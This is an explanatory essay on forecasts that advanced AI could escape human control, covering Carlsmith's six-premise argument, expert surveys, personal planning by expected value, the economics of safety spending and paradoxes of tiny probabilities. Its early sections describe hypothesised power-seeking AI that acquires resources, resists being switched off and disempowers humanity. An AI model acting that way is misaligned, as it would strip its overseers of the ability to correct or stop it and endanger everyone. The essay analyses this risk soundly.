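# Planning a life around an AI catastrophe that seems too extreme to believe

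## What is the forecast, and why is it hard to believe?

Many AI researchers, including some who build the most capable systems, think that advanced AI could escape human control and then kill or permanently disempower humanity. Few call this certain, but most give it a probability. Anyone who accepts that probability has a practical problem, because saving for a pension, building a career and raising a family are all plans for a future that the forecast puts in doubt.

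Suppose a 35-year-old woman carefully reads the argument that AI could cause a catastrophe. She accepts that companies will probably build systems better than people at research and strategy, that these systems may pursue goals nobody intended, and that people might fail to stop them. Asked how likely a catastrophe is, she says "perhaps 5%". The next morning, still accepting the argument, she pays into a pension that she can't draw until 2058. Her plans may not have caught up with her opinion, or a 5% chance may not call for different plans.

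Her "perhaps 5%" is a credence, the probability a person gives to a claim. People in the field informally call a credence in an AI catastrophe p(doom), but they mean different outcomes and periods by it, so a listener learns little from the number alone. In her case, the outcome is loss of control, in which AI systems act against human interests and people can no longer correct or stop them. The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. If her pension would be worth £400,000, and there is a 5% chance that nobody will be there to draw it, its expected value is £380,000.

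### The argument, premise by premise

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, divided the argument for loss of control into six premises. Each premise concerns the period up to 2070, and he estimated each probability assuming that the earlier premises are true.

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power (science, strategy, persuasion), that plan in pursuit of objectives, and that understand how power over people would serve those plans: 65%.
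2. There are strong incentives to build them: 80%.
3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive enough to deploy: 40%.
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way and cause over $1 trillion of damage: 65%.
5. The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity: 40%.
6. This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, an event that drastically cuts the value of the futures open to civilisation: 95%.

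The probability that all six hold is the product of the six estimates. The first two give 52%, the third lowers that to 21%, the fourth to 13.5%, and the last two to about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall figure to more than 10%.

The argument rests on the idea that power helps with almost any objective. A system with a long-term goal has a reason to acquire money and computing capacity, and to avoid being switched off, whatever the goal is. Carlsmith points out that nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but a capable planner with the wrong goal would also work against the people trying to correct it. Much of the hope concerns the fifth premise, the step from a trillion dollars of damage to the end of human control. That damage is equal to about six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far less severe than losing control, and Carlsmith expected serious failures to provoke recalls,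 laws and perhaps international bans.

None of the premises sounds outlandish, and a reader can find each one plausible yet end up with only a 5% chance of catastrophe. A slightly more confident reader, who gives each premise 90%, ends up with 53%. Carlsmith tried low and high inputs and got totals from about 1% to about 40%, and his own central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

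Multiplying the premises' probabilities can also make the estimate too low. People find it hard to imagine that the earlier premises have come true, so they may set the later probabilities too low, and each extra premise tends to lower the product. The product is also a lower bound, because catastrophe could arrive by a route outside the six premises. Carlsmith regrouped the argument into three premises (65%, 35% and 20%) and again got about 5%, but this is a weak check because he admitted he was already used to the longer version. In favor of a lower estimate, he noted that detailed visions of the future usually turn out wrong.

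### The spread of estimates

The main series of expert estimates is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, one researcher has led it four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reported the 2023 round, which had 2,778 participants who had published at leading conferences. Answers for the latest round were collected in December 2024, but the results came out only in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies and kept 1,580 of them. They think the sample probably under-represents staff of the leading AI companies, who now publish less at the leading conferences.

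Forecasting panels ask a narrower question. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the answers of AI experts, "superforecasters" (people with strong forecasting records) and the general public. The experts gave separate figures for a world where progress is slow and AI remains a capable assistant, and for one where AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) polled 272 experts about a far milder kind of catastrophe, which IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) describes in detail.

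| Estimate | Outcome | Period | Date of answers | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | Power-seeking AI permanently disempowers humanity | By 2070 | 2021; revised 2022 | About 5%; then over 10% |
| AI researchers, from Portfolio | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None set | December 2024 | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| Panel experts, slow progress, from Forecasting Research Institute | AI catastrophe in which over 10% of people die within five years | By 2030; 2050; 2100 | May–June 2026 | Median 0.08%; 1%; 2% |
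| Panel experts, rapid progress, from Forecasting Research Institute | The same | By 2030; 2050; 2100 | May–June 2026 | Median 1%; 5%; 10% |
| Experts on 24 kinds of AI risk, from IDM | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy | By 2030 | Late 2025 | Over 10% for 18 of the 24 |

Only Carlsmith's figure is limited to loss of control. The researchers' question covers extinction or disempowerment caused by AI in any way, while the panel's question excludes disempowerment that kills few people.

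The mean in the researchers' survey lies well above the median because a minority give very high answers. Portfolio reports that 51% of respondents, across three wordings of the question, gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) records a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% in 2023, so the median has since moved more than the mean. The same paper reports a mean of 50.5% on a close variant of the question among people who had chosen to attend a talk on the subject at Harvard, so the result depends at least as much on who answers as on what they know. Asking language models doesn't avoid this problem. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) questioned 241 of them, but models trained on public text have very likely absorbed the published surveys.

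Individual researchers' estimates of the probability of "doom" from AI range from nearly 0% to nearly 100%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists the machine learning pioneers Yann LeCun at below 0.01% and Yoshua Bengio at 20%, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky at above 95%, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9%. It gives no dates for these figures and warns that "doom" means extinction to some people and permanent disempowerment to others.

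Some statements from 2026 are more exact. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work on neural networks, told the BBC in September that a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", according to IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 50%, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Expert Says He Stopped Saving for Retirement*. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more, without giving a date, and calls his own number "ridiculously high" in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

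"Low probability" is a fair description of LeCun's figure, and of the panel's 0.08% by 2030. It does not fit 10%. Nobody would board an aircraft with a one-in-ten chance of crashing. The period matters as much as the percentage, and the annual hazard brings this out: the probability that the catastrophe happens in a given year, if it has not happened before. Spread evenly, 10% within a decade is about 1% a year. Carlsmith's original 5%, spread over the 49 years to 2070, is about 0.1% a year. The second forecast is half the first, and its yearly risk is a tenth. (Even spreading is a simplification, since most forecasters expect the danger to rise as AI systems improve.)

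None of these numbers is a measured frequency. An insurer can count past house fires, but there is no record of earlier civilisations that built superhuman AI. Hinton calls his figure a gut feeling. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that expert surveys suffer from selection bias and that different framings produce substantially different answers. In the latest survey of researchers, respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but they didn't give the same chance to all occupations being automatable until 2098. Since wording can shift answers by 56 years, we shouldn't expect much precision from estimates of extinction. The estimates still carry some information, because someone who puts the risk at 10% would accept very different bets from someone who puts it at 0.01%.

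### Why the experts disagree

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of belief. One group sees AI as a controllable tool and tends to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch off a system that behaves badly, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. The other group sees AI as an uncontrollable agent that will develop drives towards self-preservation and control. Even so, 77% of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

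An expert who expects AI systems to be tools without goals will give Carlsmith's second premise a low probability, and one who trusts that people could switch them off will give the fifth a low one. Lowering both premises to 5% and keeping the other four the same cuts the product from 5% to 0.04%. Two disagreements about what AI systems will be like can therefore produce a hundredfold gap, even when experts agree on the logic. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) gives a similar case from optimists, that dangerous systems would still need people to build and run things in the physical world and that societies have usually fixed such problems as they appeared.

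Field also found that the least worried experts knew least about the safety literature. About 63% of the sample had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that different goals lead to the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Knowledge may produce concern, but worried people also have more reason to read about safety, and this sample is too limited to show which explanation is right. Only about a tenth of the people invited replied, and most of the roughly ten safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme.

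### September 2026, and the difficulty of belief

These figures had circulated among specialists for years. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned and accused both companies on X of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, backed him and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board that week, saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026).

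*An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the post had more than 150 million views within two days. Forlini complained that Coxon did not say what anyone should do. He named no project to stop and no law to pass, and he appealed mainly to other researchers in the laboratories. A friend of Forlini's, an arts reporter, had asked for her thoughts on the coming apocalypse "and what to do about it", and she found nothing in the post to pass on. She did credit him with giving up his Anthropic shares. Her criticism that he offered no plan is fair, but it doesn't show that his warning is wrong.

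Many Americans already thought the forecast plausible. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites a YouGov poll of October 2025 in which 53% of American adults thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that about two-thirds of respondents in another American poll, taken after the September warnings, saw at least a moderate risk. Answering a poll doesn't commit anyone to anything, so these results are poor evidence of settled belief. But the researchers show a milder form of the same pattern. Portfolio mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 of them in which only 3% named existential risk, unprompted, as their chief concern.

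The forecast is hard to believe partly because it reaches an extraordinary conclusion through ordinary steps. Nobody remembers anything like it, daily life offers no sign of it, and readers looking for guidance find eminent people giving odds of both 0.01% and 99.9%. People also interpret the percentages differently. Axios observes that inside a laboratory, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a new technology, while people outside hear it as if a safety officer were announcing the odds of a crash.

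The woman with the pension faces three questions that are easy to confuse. The first is how likely the evidence makes the catastrophe, and whether 5% is too high or far too low. Her behaviour has no bearing on the answer. The second is what a 5% chance implies for her decisions, which may differ from one decision to the next. It takes £20,000 off the expected value of a £400,000 pension, which is hardly a reason to stop paying in, but a 5% chance that everyone she knows will die might be a reason to change her job or her vote. The third is why she felt and behaved the next morning exactly as she had the day before. If 5% gives her no reason to touch the pension, her calm about the pension needs no special explanation, though her calm about everything else might.

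## What does expected value recommend when the bad outcome would end every plan?

The woman with the pension has to decide how to live while the risk exists and how much to give up, alone or with others, to reduce it. She takes the 5% as given when she plans her life, but she is trying to lower it when she pays for safety research or votes for a government that will.

### Comparing two plans

Write p for the probability of catastrophe. The expected value of a plan is then:

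expected value = p × (value if catastrophe comes) + (1 − p) × (value if it does not)

"Value" covers everything she cares about over her whole life, measured on any scale she uses consistently. The years before a catastrophe count too, since a 35-year-old who dies at 45 still gets ten more years.

Suppose she is choosing between a long-term plan (train for a demanding profession, save, buy a house) and living for the present (work less, travel, spend). The values here are invented. In a normal future the long-term plan is worth 100 and living for the present is worth 70. If catastrophe comes in ten years they are worth 30 and 40, because the long-term planner spends much of a short life preparing for a future that never arrives. With a 5% risk:

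- long-term plan: 0.05 × 30 + 0.95 × 100 = 96.5
- living for the present: 0.05 × 40 + 0.95 × 70 = 68.5

Without any risk the long-term plan would lead by 30 points. The 5% risk reduces its lead to 28.

Only the differences between the plans affect this lead. The long-term plan is 30 points better in a normal future and 10 points worse in a catastrophe, so its lead is (1 − p) × 30 − p × 10. Suppose she decides that the catastrophe would be far worse than she first thought, and subtracts another 1,000 points from the value of each plan in a catastrophe. Each expected value falls by 50, and the lead is still 28. However bad the catastrophe would be, it gives her no reason to choose one plan over another unless the plans would fare differently in it. Its severity does affect how much she should give up to prevent it.

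At the break-even probability, the two plans have the same expected value. Here, (1 − p) × 30 equals p × 10 when p is 30 ÷ (30 + 10), or 75%. In general, the break-even probability is the long-term plan's advantage in a normal future divided by the sum of that advantage and the plan's disadvantage in a catastrophe.

### When the answer flips

| Situation | Normal future: long-term, present | Catastrophe: long-term, present | Break-even probability |
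|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe in ten years | 100, 70 | 30, 40 | 75% |
| Catastrophe in one year | 100, 70 | 3, 4 | 97% |
| Catastrophe in thirty years | 100, 70 | 80, 65 | None: the long-term plan wins either way |
| Ten years of sacrifice for a small reward | 100, 98 | 30, 40 | 17% |
| Harsher sacrifice for a tiny reward | 100, 99 | 20, 40 | 4.8% |

An earlier catastrophe doesn't always strengthen the case for living for the present. If it comes within a year, the two plans have little time to diverge. If it comes after thirty years, the long-term planner has already enjoyed many of the rewards. The worst time for her is when her sacrifices are complete and the rewards are about to begin, such as at the end of a long medical training.

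At 5%, a plan has to lose more than 19 times as much in a catastrophe as it gains in a normal future before she should drop it. At 10% the ratio is 9, and at 50% it is 1. Few whole lives look like the last row of the table, but some single choices do. If she keeps postponing a trip with elderly parents to save a little on the fare, she gains almost nothing in a normal future and could lose the trip altogether. A small risk may be a reason to take the trip this year and no reason to abandon her profession. (How much to save is a finer question, with formulas of its own.)

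These values are guesses, because nobody can measure a life on a scale of 100. But she only needs to know whether her probability of catastrophe is above or below the break-even probability. If she halves the long-term plan's advantage to 15 and triples its disadvantage to 30, the break-even probability falls to 33%, which is still far above her 5%. Someone who thinks catastrophe has a 50% chance can't settle the choice this way, because reasonable guesses put the break-even probability on both sides of 50%.

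Another objection is that the formula treats catastrophe as a single outcome, when people might survive a loss of control. Adding a third term fixes this. Suppose her 5% consists of a 2% chance that everyone dies in ten years and a 3% chance that people live on without power over their future. The normal future contributes 28.5 points to the long-term plan's lead, and the deadly one takes away 0.2. To reverse the choice, living for the present would have to beat the long-term plan by more than 940 points in the remaining 3%, on a scale where a good life is worth 100. She can therefore choose without knowing whether her savings would be worthless in that future or her skills and friendships would matter more than ever. If she gave that future a 60% chance instead of 3%, a difference of 19 points would reverse the choice, and she would have to think hard about what such a life would be like.

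### Playing to your outs

In card games, an "out" is a card still to come that would rescue a losing player. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022) borrows the idea from Magic: The Gathering. A player who is far behind in that game will usually lose if they only limit the damage, so the better strategy is to work out which draws could still win and play as if one of them were coming. The essay replied to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had suggested that people working on AI safety should aim to "die with dignity". It advised them to keep looking for plans that might work.

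For private plans, the same idea means choosing for the futures in which the choice still matters. If two plans are worth the same in a catastrophe, the one that does better in the other futures has the higher expected value, even if those futures are unlikely. *Hedging and Survival-Weighted Planning* (2026), a blog post by someone who thinks an AI disaster is the most likely outcome, applies this to daily life. The blogger concludes that "even doomers should plant some trees", and has planted two avocado trees that will need about a decade to bear fruit.

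Planning for survival can also lead to unusual choices. The blogger and their spouse sold their OpenAI shares in 2025, mainly because they expected the shares to be worthless in any future where they were alive to spend the money in 2040. Suppose a share has an even chance of reaching $300 just before a catastrophe and an even chance of falling to $20 in a future where people survive. Its average price is $160, but someone saving for old age should compare only the $20 with the cash on offer today. Futures in which people survive may look very different from the present, so a plan that suits an ordinary future may not suit them.

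The method is easy to abuse. A card player can often work out which cards would help, but commenters on the 2022 essay objected that nobody knows all their outs in life. The essay acknowledges the danger of settling on "comfortable improbabilities". Suppose the woman assumes that regulation will succeed, that her profession will survive automation, and that pension rules will stay as they are. If each assumption independently has a 50% chance of being true, she has planned, perhaps without noticing, for a future with a probability of 12.5%.

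She also can't ignore the catastrophe when her plans differ in the years before it. At a 90% risk, the long-term plan in the first example is worth 37 and living for the present is worth 43. Someone who chose the long-term plan because "nothing matters if we all die" would lose six points of expected value because she left out the ten years that would probably be her last.

The same slogan is a worse guide to prevention, where people's actions can change the probability. The avocado planter, who treats hedging and changing the odds as separate tasks, has also joined a protest against the AI race.

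### What a smaller risk is worth

Governments compare a reduction in risk with its cost by using the value of a statistical life, which economists derive from people's choices about small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Shulman and Thornley describe two ways of finding the figure in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* Researchers can either ask people what they would pay, or observe what they spend on smoke alarms and bicycle helmets and how much extra employers pay for dangerous work.

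At $10 million per life, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, and reducing the risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth $10,000. These sums can exceed a year's income because they cover the whole remaining lifetime. The method is less reliable for larger risks. Removing a 5% risk would be worth $500,000, which most people could not pay, and the $10 million figure comes from choices about much smaller risks.

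Cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points for all 340 million Americans is worth $3.4 trillion. Imagine that a programme could do this for exactly that price, and that the woman, now an American, sends it $10,000. If the benefit grows in proportion to the money, she lowers everyone's risk by about three in a trillion. That reduction is worth three thousandths of a cent to her and $10,000 to all 340 million people together. A purely selfish person would therefore keep the money, but could sensibly vote for a tax that made everyone pay.

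Shulman and Thornley make this kind of case for American spending on nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI. They propose measures costing less than $400 billion over ten years, and estimate that these would cut the chance of a global catastrophe, defined as one that kills at least 5 billion people, by at least 0.1 percentage points. Each American's risk of death would then fall by about 0.055 points. That would save 181,500 American lives on average, worth $1.27 trillion at a cautious $7 million each. After discounting at 7% a year for a decade, the benefit is $646 billion, which is still well above the cost and doesn't count the lives saved in other countries. The weakest part of the argument is the 0.1-point estimate, which they defend as a low bar because the measures would only have to prevent a catastrophe in at least one of a thousand imagined versions of the world. They also allot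 at most $10 billion to AI, so their calculation supports preparing for catastrophes in general better than it supports any particular budget for AI safety.

### Jones's estimate

The best-known calculation for AI alone comes from the Stanford economist Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*. Jones starts with Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP through reduced economic activity in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least that large, so a similar sacrifice might be worthwhile. Jones treats the comparison cautiously, since the pandemic was short and there is little reason to think that 4% was the right amount.

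In his model, a typical person divides income between consumption, c, and spending on safety, x. A single risk of extinction, δ(x), falls as x rises. The person chooses x to maximise:

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V

Here u(c) is the enjoyment from consumption now, V is the value of the rest of life, and β discounts it because it lies in the future. The best choice is the point at which one more dollar for safety costs as much enjoyment today as it adds in expected future life. If s is the share of income spent on safety, this condition becomes:

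s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness of spending × risk × value of life

"Effectiveness" is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones first tries deliberately low values: an effectiveness of 0.01, a risk of 1%, and a life worth 180 years of consumption ($10 million divided by $56,000). The product of these three values is 1.8%.

For the full calculation, he assumes a 1% risk that arrives after ten years. Unlimited spending could cut it to 0.5%, and spending one year's GDP would get halfway there, to 0.75%. Counting only people now alive, he finds that spending should be 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, but this figure changes a lot with the assumptions.

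| Change to Jones's assumptions | Best spending, % of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8 |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3 |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2 |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5 |
| Life worth $5 million | 8.3 |
| One future generation counts, equal in size to the present one | 29.5 |

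The best amount to spend is below 15.8% if spending works badly, because it reduces the risk too little to justify much sacrifice, and also if it works very well, because less is needed. If the risk is only 0.1%, or if spending is five times less effective than he assumes, the best amount is zero because the money does more good elsewhere. This reason is separate from the idea, which some philosophers defend, that a 0.1% risk is too small to count.

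Jones then ran 10 million simulations, drawing the uncertain values at random from ranges he had chosen, with the risk between 0% and 2%. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP. In 65.1% of runs the best amount was at least 1%, and in 33.1% it was zero. These percentages are shares of the combinations of assumptions he sampled, so they don't give the probability that spending is worthwhile. A government also has to choose one budget before it knows how well the money will work, whereas the simulations found a separate best amount for each run.

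The headline figure of 15.8% of GDP fails a simpler check. Spending that much for ten years costs about $134,000 a person. In the model it lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%, which at $10 million a life is worth only $33,000. The likely cause is that the model compares ten years of spending with a value of life measured in single years of consumption, which makes the sacrifice look ten times too small. In his introduction, however, Jones does spread the $100,000 over the years before the risk arrives.

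The best amount to spend depends on the risk multiplied by the value of life, so dividing the value of life by ten has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten. With this correction, the best amount for a 5% risk is 8.3% of GDP, which the table gives for a 0.5% risk, and the best amount for a 10% risk is 15.8%. For a 1% risk, it is nothing unless safety spending works better than Jones assumes. The averages from his simulations are too high for the same reason.

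His broader claim could still hold. "The right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now," he told Gilson (2026), whose article for Stanford's business school puts 1% of American GDP at more than $310 billion. Spending that much each year for ten years would cost $3.1 trillion, and the programme would pay for itself if it cut the risk of death by about 0.09 percentage points. In his August 2025 slides, Jones calls a third of that rate, about $100 billion a year, straightforward to justify. Over ten years, that spending would pay for itself if it cut the risk by only 0.03 points.

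If the woman's 5% is the chance that everyone dies in ten years, her long-term plan still leads, by 28 points instead of 30, and under the corrected model her country should spend 8.3% of its GDP on safety. She can pay into her pension and vote for that budget without contradicting herself, because her own plans can do little about the catastrophe, while a national programme might prevent it, which would benefit every citizen.

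### What the money buys, and what extinction costs

This all depends on how much risk the spending would remove, which nobody has measured. Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York pointed out in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* that the costs of the Covid response were well defined, while the nature of an investment in AI safety is much less clear. Besides requiring money, many proposed safety measures would slow AI development and so delay its benefits.

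Another model shows how far assumptions about effectiveness can differ. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, imagines a laboratory moving computing power from its customers to safety research during the 18 months in which AI overtakes top human experts. Customers lose 11.5% of the value they would have received in that period. The probability of a permanent loss of control falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial risk is lower. So a loss to one company's customers cuts the risk by 32% or 44%, whereas Jones assumes that spending a whole year's American GDP would cut it by a quarter. Gan describes these figures as a scenario built from judgments about risk, so they don't show that Jones is too pessimistic, but the gap between the two assumptions explains why two people who both put the risk at 5% could disagree completely about the budget.

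The value placed on each life can also be challenged. In *Existential AI risk*, Chevalier (2025) agrees that society should invest significantly more in reducing the risk, but questions whether the loss of everyone equals the sum of individual losses. She tests this with a rough estimate that the United States has spent about $3 billion to cut 0.0012 percentage points off the chance that an asteroid wipes out its population over ten years. That saves about 4,000 lives on average, which implies a value of about $750,000 per life, a tenth of the comparable figure in Jones's model. At that value, and with Jones's assumptions about how effective spending is, even a 5% risk from AI would justify no spending.

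Low spending is poor evidence that people care little about extinction, though. In a 2023 survey that Chevalier cites, 60% of American adults thought asteroid defence should be NASA's highest priority. She suggests spending may be low because the public struggles to judge small probabilities, and because countries leave the work to others when they can't keep the benefit to themselves. A country that makes AI safer also protects its rivals, whereas people who stayed at home during Covid mainly protected themselves.

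Jones's calculation also leaves out any catastrophe that people survive. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, compare futures in which a misaligned AI kills everyone at once, kills them later, or leaves them alive in a permanently and drastically worse state. They find that a benevolent planner would invest substantially in safety even if the probability of such futures were low. If the risk can't be brought to zero, the planner may prefer not to build the technology at all. That preference reverses if enjoyment can rise without limit as people grow richer, because the gains from a good outcome can then outweigh extinction. The planner would then accept a larger risk, but would still spend a great deal to reduce it.

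## When is a probability small enough to ignore?

One American's $10,000 gift to a national safety programme cuts the risk by about three in a trillion. Many people feel that a chance this small can be ignored, however many lives are at stake. Mathematicians and philosophers have been trying since 1714 to turn that feeling into a rule, but every rule so far has had consequences that are hard to accept.

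### The mugger's arithmetic

Yudkowsky (2007), in *Pascal's Mugging*, imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. 3↑↑3 is 7,625,597,484,987, 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents (three to the power of three to the power of three, and so on) with that many levels, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger still. The stranger is almost certainly lying, but if the listener gives the threat any credence above zero and multiplies it by that many deaths, paying the five dollars seems worthwhile.

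She might reply that bigger threats deserve less belief. If her credence halved each time the threatened number doubled, the mugger would gain nothing by raising it. Yudkowsky points out that Solomonoff induction, a standard formal method for assigning higher credences to simpler hypotheses, doesn't work like this. It makes a hypothesis less probable the longer the shortest program that describes it. A very short program can describe 3↑↑↑↑3. Adding another arrow makes the program slightly longer and the threat slightly less probable, but it increases the number of deaths by a far larger factor. Some commenters on the post objected that paying might be as likely to cause the deaths as to prevent them. But the two probabilities would have to be exactly equal, since any difference, multiplied by 3↑↑↑↑3, would outweigh everything else.

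*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) describes a mugger who has forgotten his gun and asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet. It contains 10 livres, which Pascal values as much as one happy day. In return, the mugger promises to use magic to add 1,000 quadrillion happy days to Pascal's life. Pascal thinks there is one chance in 10 quadrillion that the mugger will deliver, so he would give up one happy day and gain 100 on average. He can find no flaw in the mathematics, and he hands over the wallet.

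Philosophers call the general view fanaticism. Kosonen's *Expected Value Fanaticism* defines it as the view that, for any probability p above zero and any finite amount of utility u, there is some larger amount U such that a chance p of U, and otherwise nothing, is better than u for certain. Maximizing expected value implies fanaticism if value has no upper limit, because a chance p of U is worth p × U, which exceeds u whenever U is greater than u ÷ p. In one of Kosonen's examples, one charity saves a life for certain, while another has a probability of 10⁻²⁶ of saving 10²⁷ lives. The second saves ten lives in expectation, so an expected-value reasoner would choose it and let one person die, even though it will almost certainly save no one.

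### Reckless, timid or non-transitive

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that replacing expected value with a better rule won't be enough. In its story, a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%. He keeps offering swaps, each of which multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Every swap looks like a bargain. After ten swaps, the ticket gives a 99% chance of 10 billion years. After 693, the chance is just under a half. After 50,000, it is less than one in 10²¹, and the ticket holder dies that night.

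Any theory of how to value uncertain prospects has to deal with this sequence in at least one of three ways:

- It is reckless if, for any finite payoff and any positive probability, however tiny, there is some larger finite payoff that is better to have at that probability than the first payoff for certain. This is nearly the same as fanaticism.
- It is timid if there is a payoff so good that no finite increase in its size can make up for a slight fall in its probability, however strictly one defines "slight".
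- It is non-transitive if A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

If the theory isn't timid, a large enough prize can always make the next swap worthwhile. If the theory is also transitive, the last ticket must be better than the first, so the theory is reckless.

Some philosophers accept this result. Hayden Wilkinson published a long defence of fanaticism in 2022, and Kosonen sets out several arguments for it. One relies on a very modest principle called stochastic dominance. Option A stochastically dominates option B if, for every level of value, A is at least as likely as B to produce a result at least that good, and for some level it is more likely. It is hard to see why anyone would then choose B.

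Here is the argument with small numbers. Someone on Earth must choose between one happy life for certain and a 10% chance of 11 happy lives. On a distant planet that the choice can't affect, there will be no happy lives if the gamble on Earth would pay off, and otherwise any number from 1 to 10, each with a 9% probability. The totals for both planets are:

| Total happy lives | Probability with the certain life | Probability with the gamble |
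|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9% |
| 2, 3, and so on up to 10 | 9% each | 9% each |
| 11 | 9% | 10% |

The gamble moves one percentage point of probability from a total of 1 to a total of 11, so it dominates. A principle called separability says that uncertainty about a place nobody can affect has no bearing on what to do here. If separability holds, the gamble must be better on Earth whatever the other planet is like. The same argument applies to a one-in-a-million chance of 1,000,001 lives, and to any smaller chance with a large enough prize.

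Separability is open to doubt. Kosonen notes that its general form, which also covers gambles with infinitely many possible results, contradicts stochastic dominance. Recklessness has problems too. Beckstead and Thomas prove, from weak assumptions, that anyone reckless about finite rewards must prefer any chance of an infinite reward to any finite reward for certain. Nobody can be completely sure that infinite value is out of reach, so a practising fanatic would have to spend their life chasing tiny chances of it, as Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* argues.

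### Rounding down to zero

The oldest remedy is to ignore small probabilities. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in a letter of 1714, and Monton's *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019) revived it as "Nicolausian discounting", which sets every very small probability to zero before calculating expected values, whatever is at stake. Under this rule, Pascal would refuse to give his wallet to a mugger who promises a huge but very improbable reward. Monton defends the rule on the grounds that people who always maximise expected utility can, with high probability, end up needlessly poor and close to death.

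The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon proposed a well-known threshold of 1 in 10,000. That is high, since people reasonably pay to remove risks of about this size, as when they buy smoke alarms, and the usual figures for the value of a statistical life come from such payments. *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives 10⁻²⁰ as an example of a probability that people are tempted to disregard. Buffon's figure is 10 quadrillion times larger, and the idea of discounting small probabilities gives no reason to choose any particular point between the two. Any exact threshold also gives full weight to a project just above it and none to a nearly identical project just below it.

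The rule also depends on how one divides up the possibilities. Beckstead and Thomas give the example of a 50% chance of ten happy years. Treated as one outcome, it is far above any threshold. But those years could unfold in countless slightly different ways, each with a probability below the threshold, and someone who listed them separately would value the offer at nothing. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, argues that no version which ignores improbable states can avoid this problem. He adds that anyone using such a rule will be indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one if both fall below the threshold.

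Small risks also add up. Someone who uses Buffon's threshold would treat a daily habit with a 1-in-20,000 chance of killing them as having zero risk each day. Over 20 years, the chance that the habit kills them is 31%.

Beckstead and Thomas describe a repaired version, tail discounting. It ranks outcomes from worst to best, rather than judging them one by one, and sets aside the extremes at each end, up to the threshold probability. The choice then depends on the expected value of what remains, and the extremes only break ties. Dividing an outcome into smaller pieces no longer changes the result, because the pieces stay next to each other in the ranking and their probabilities are added together.

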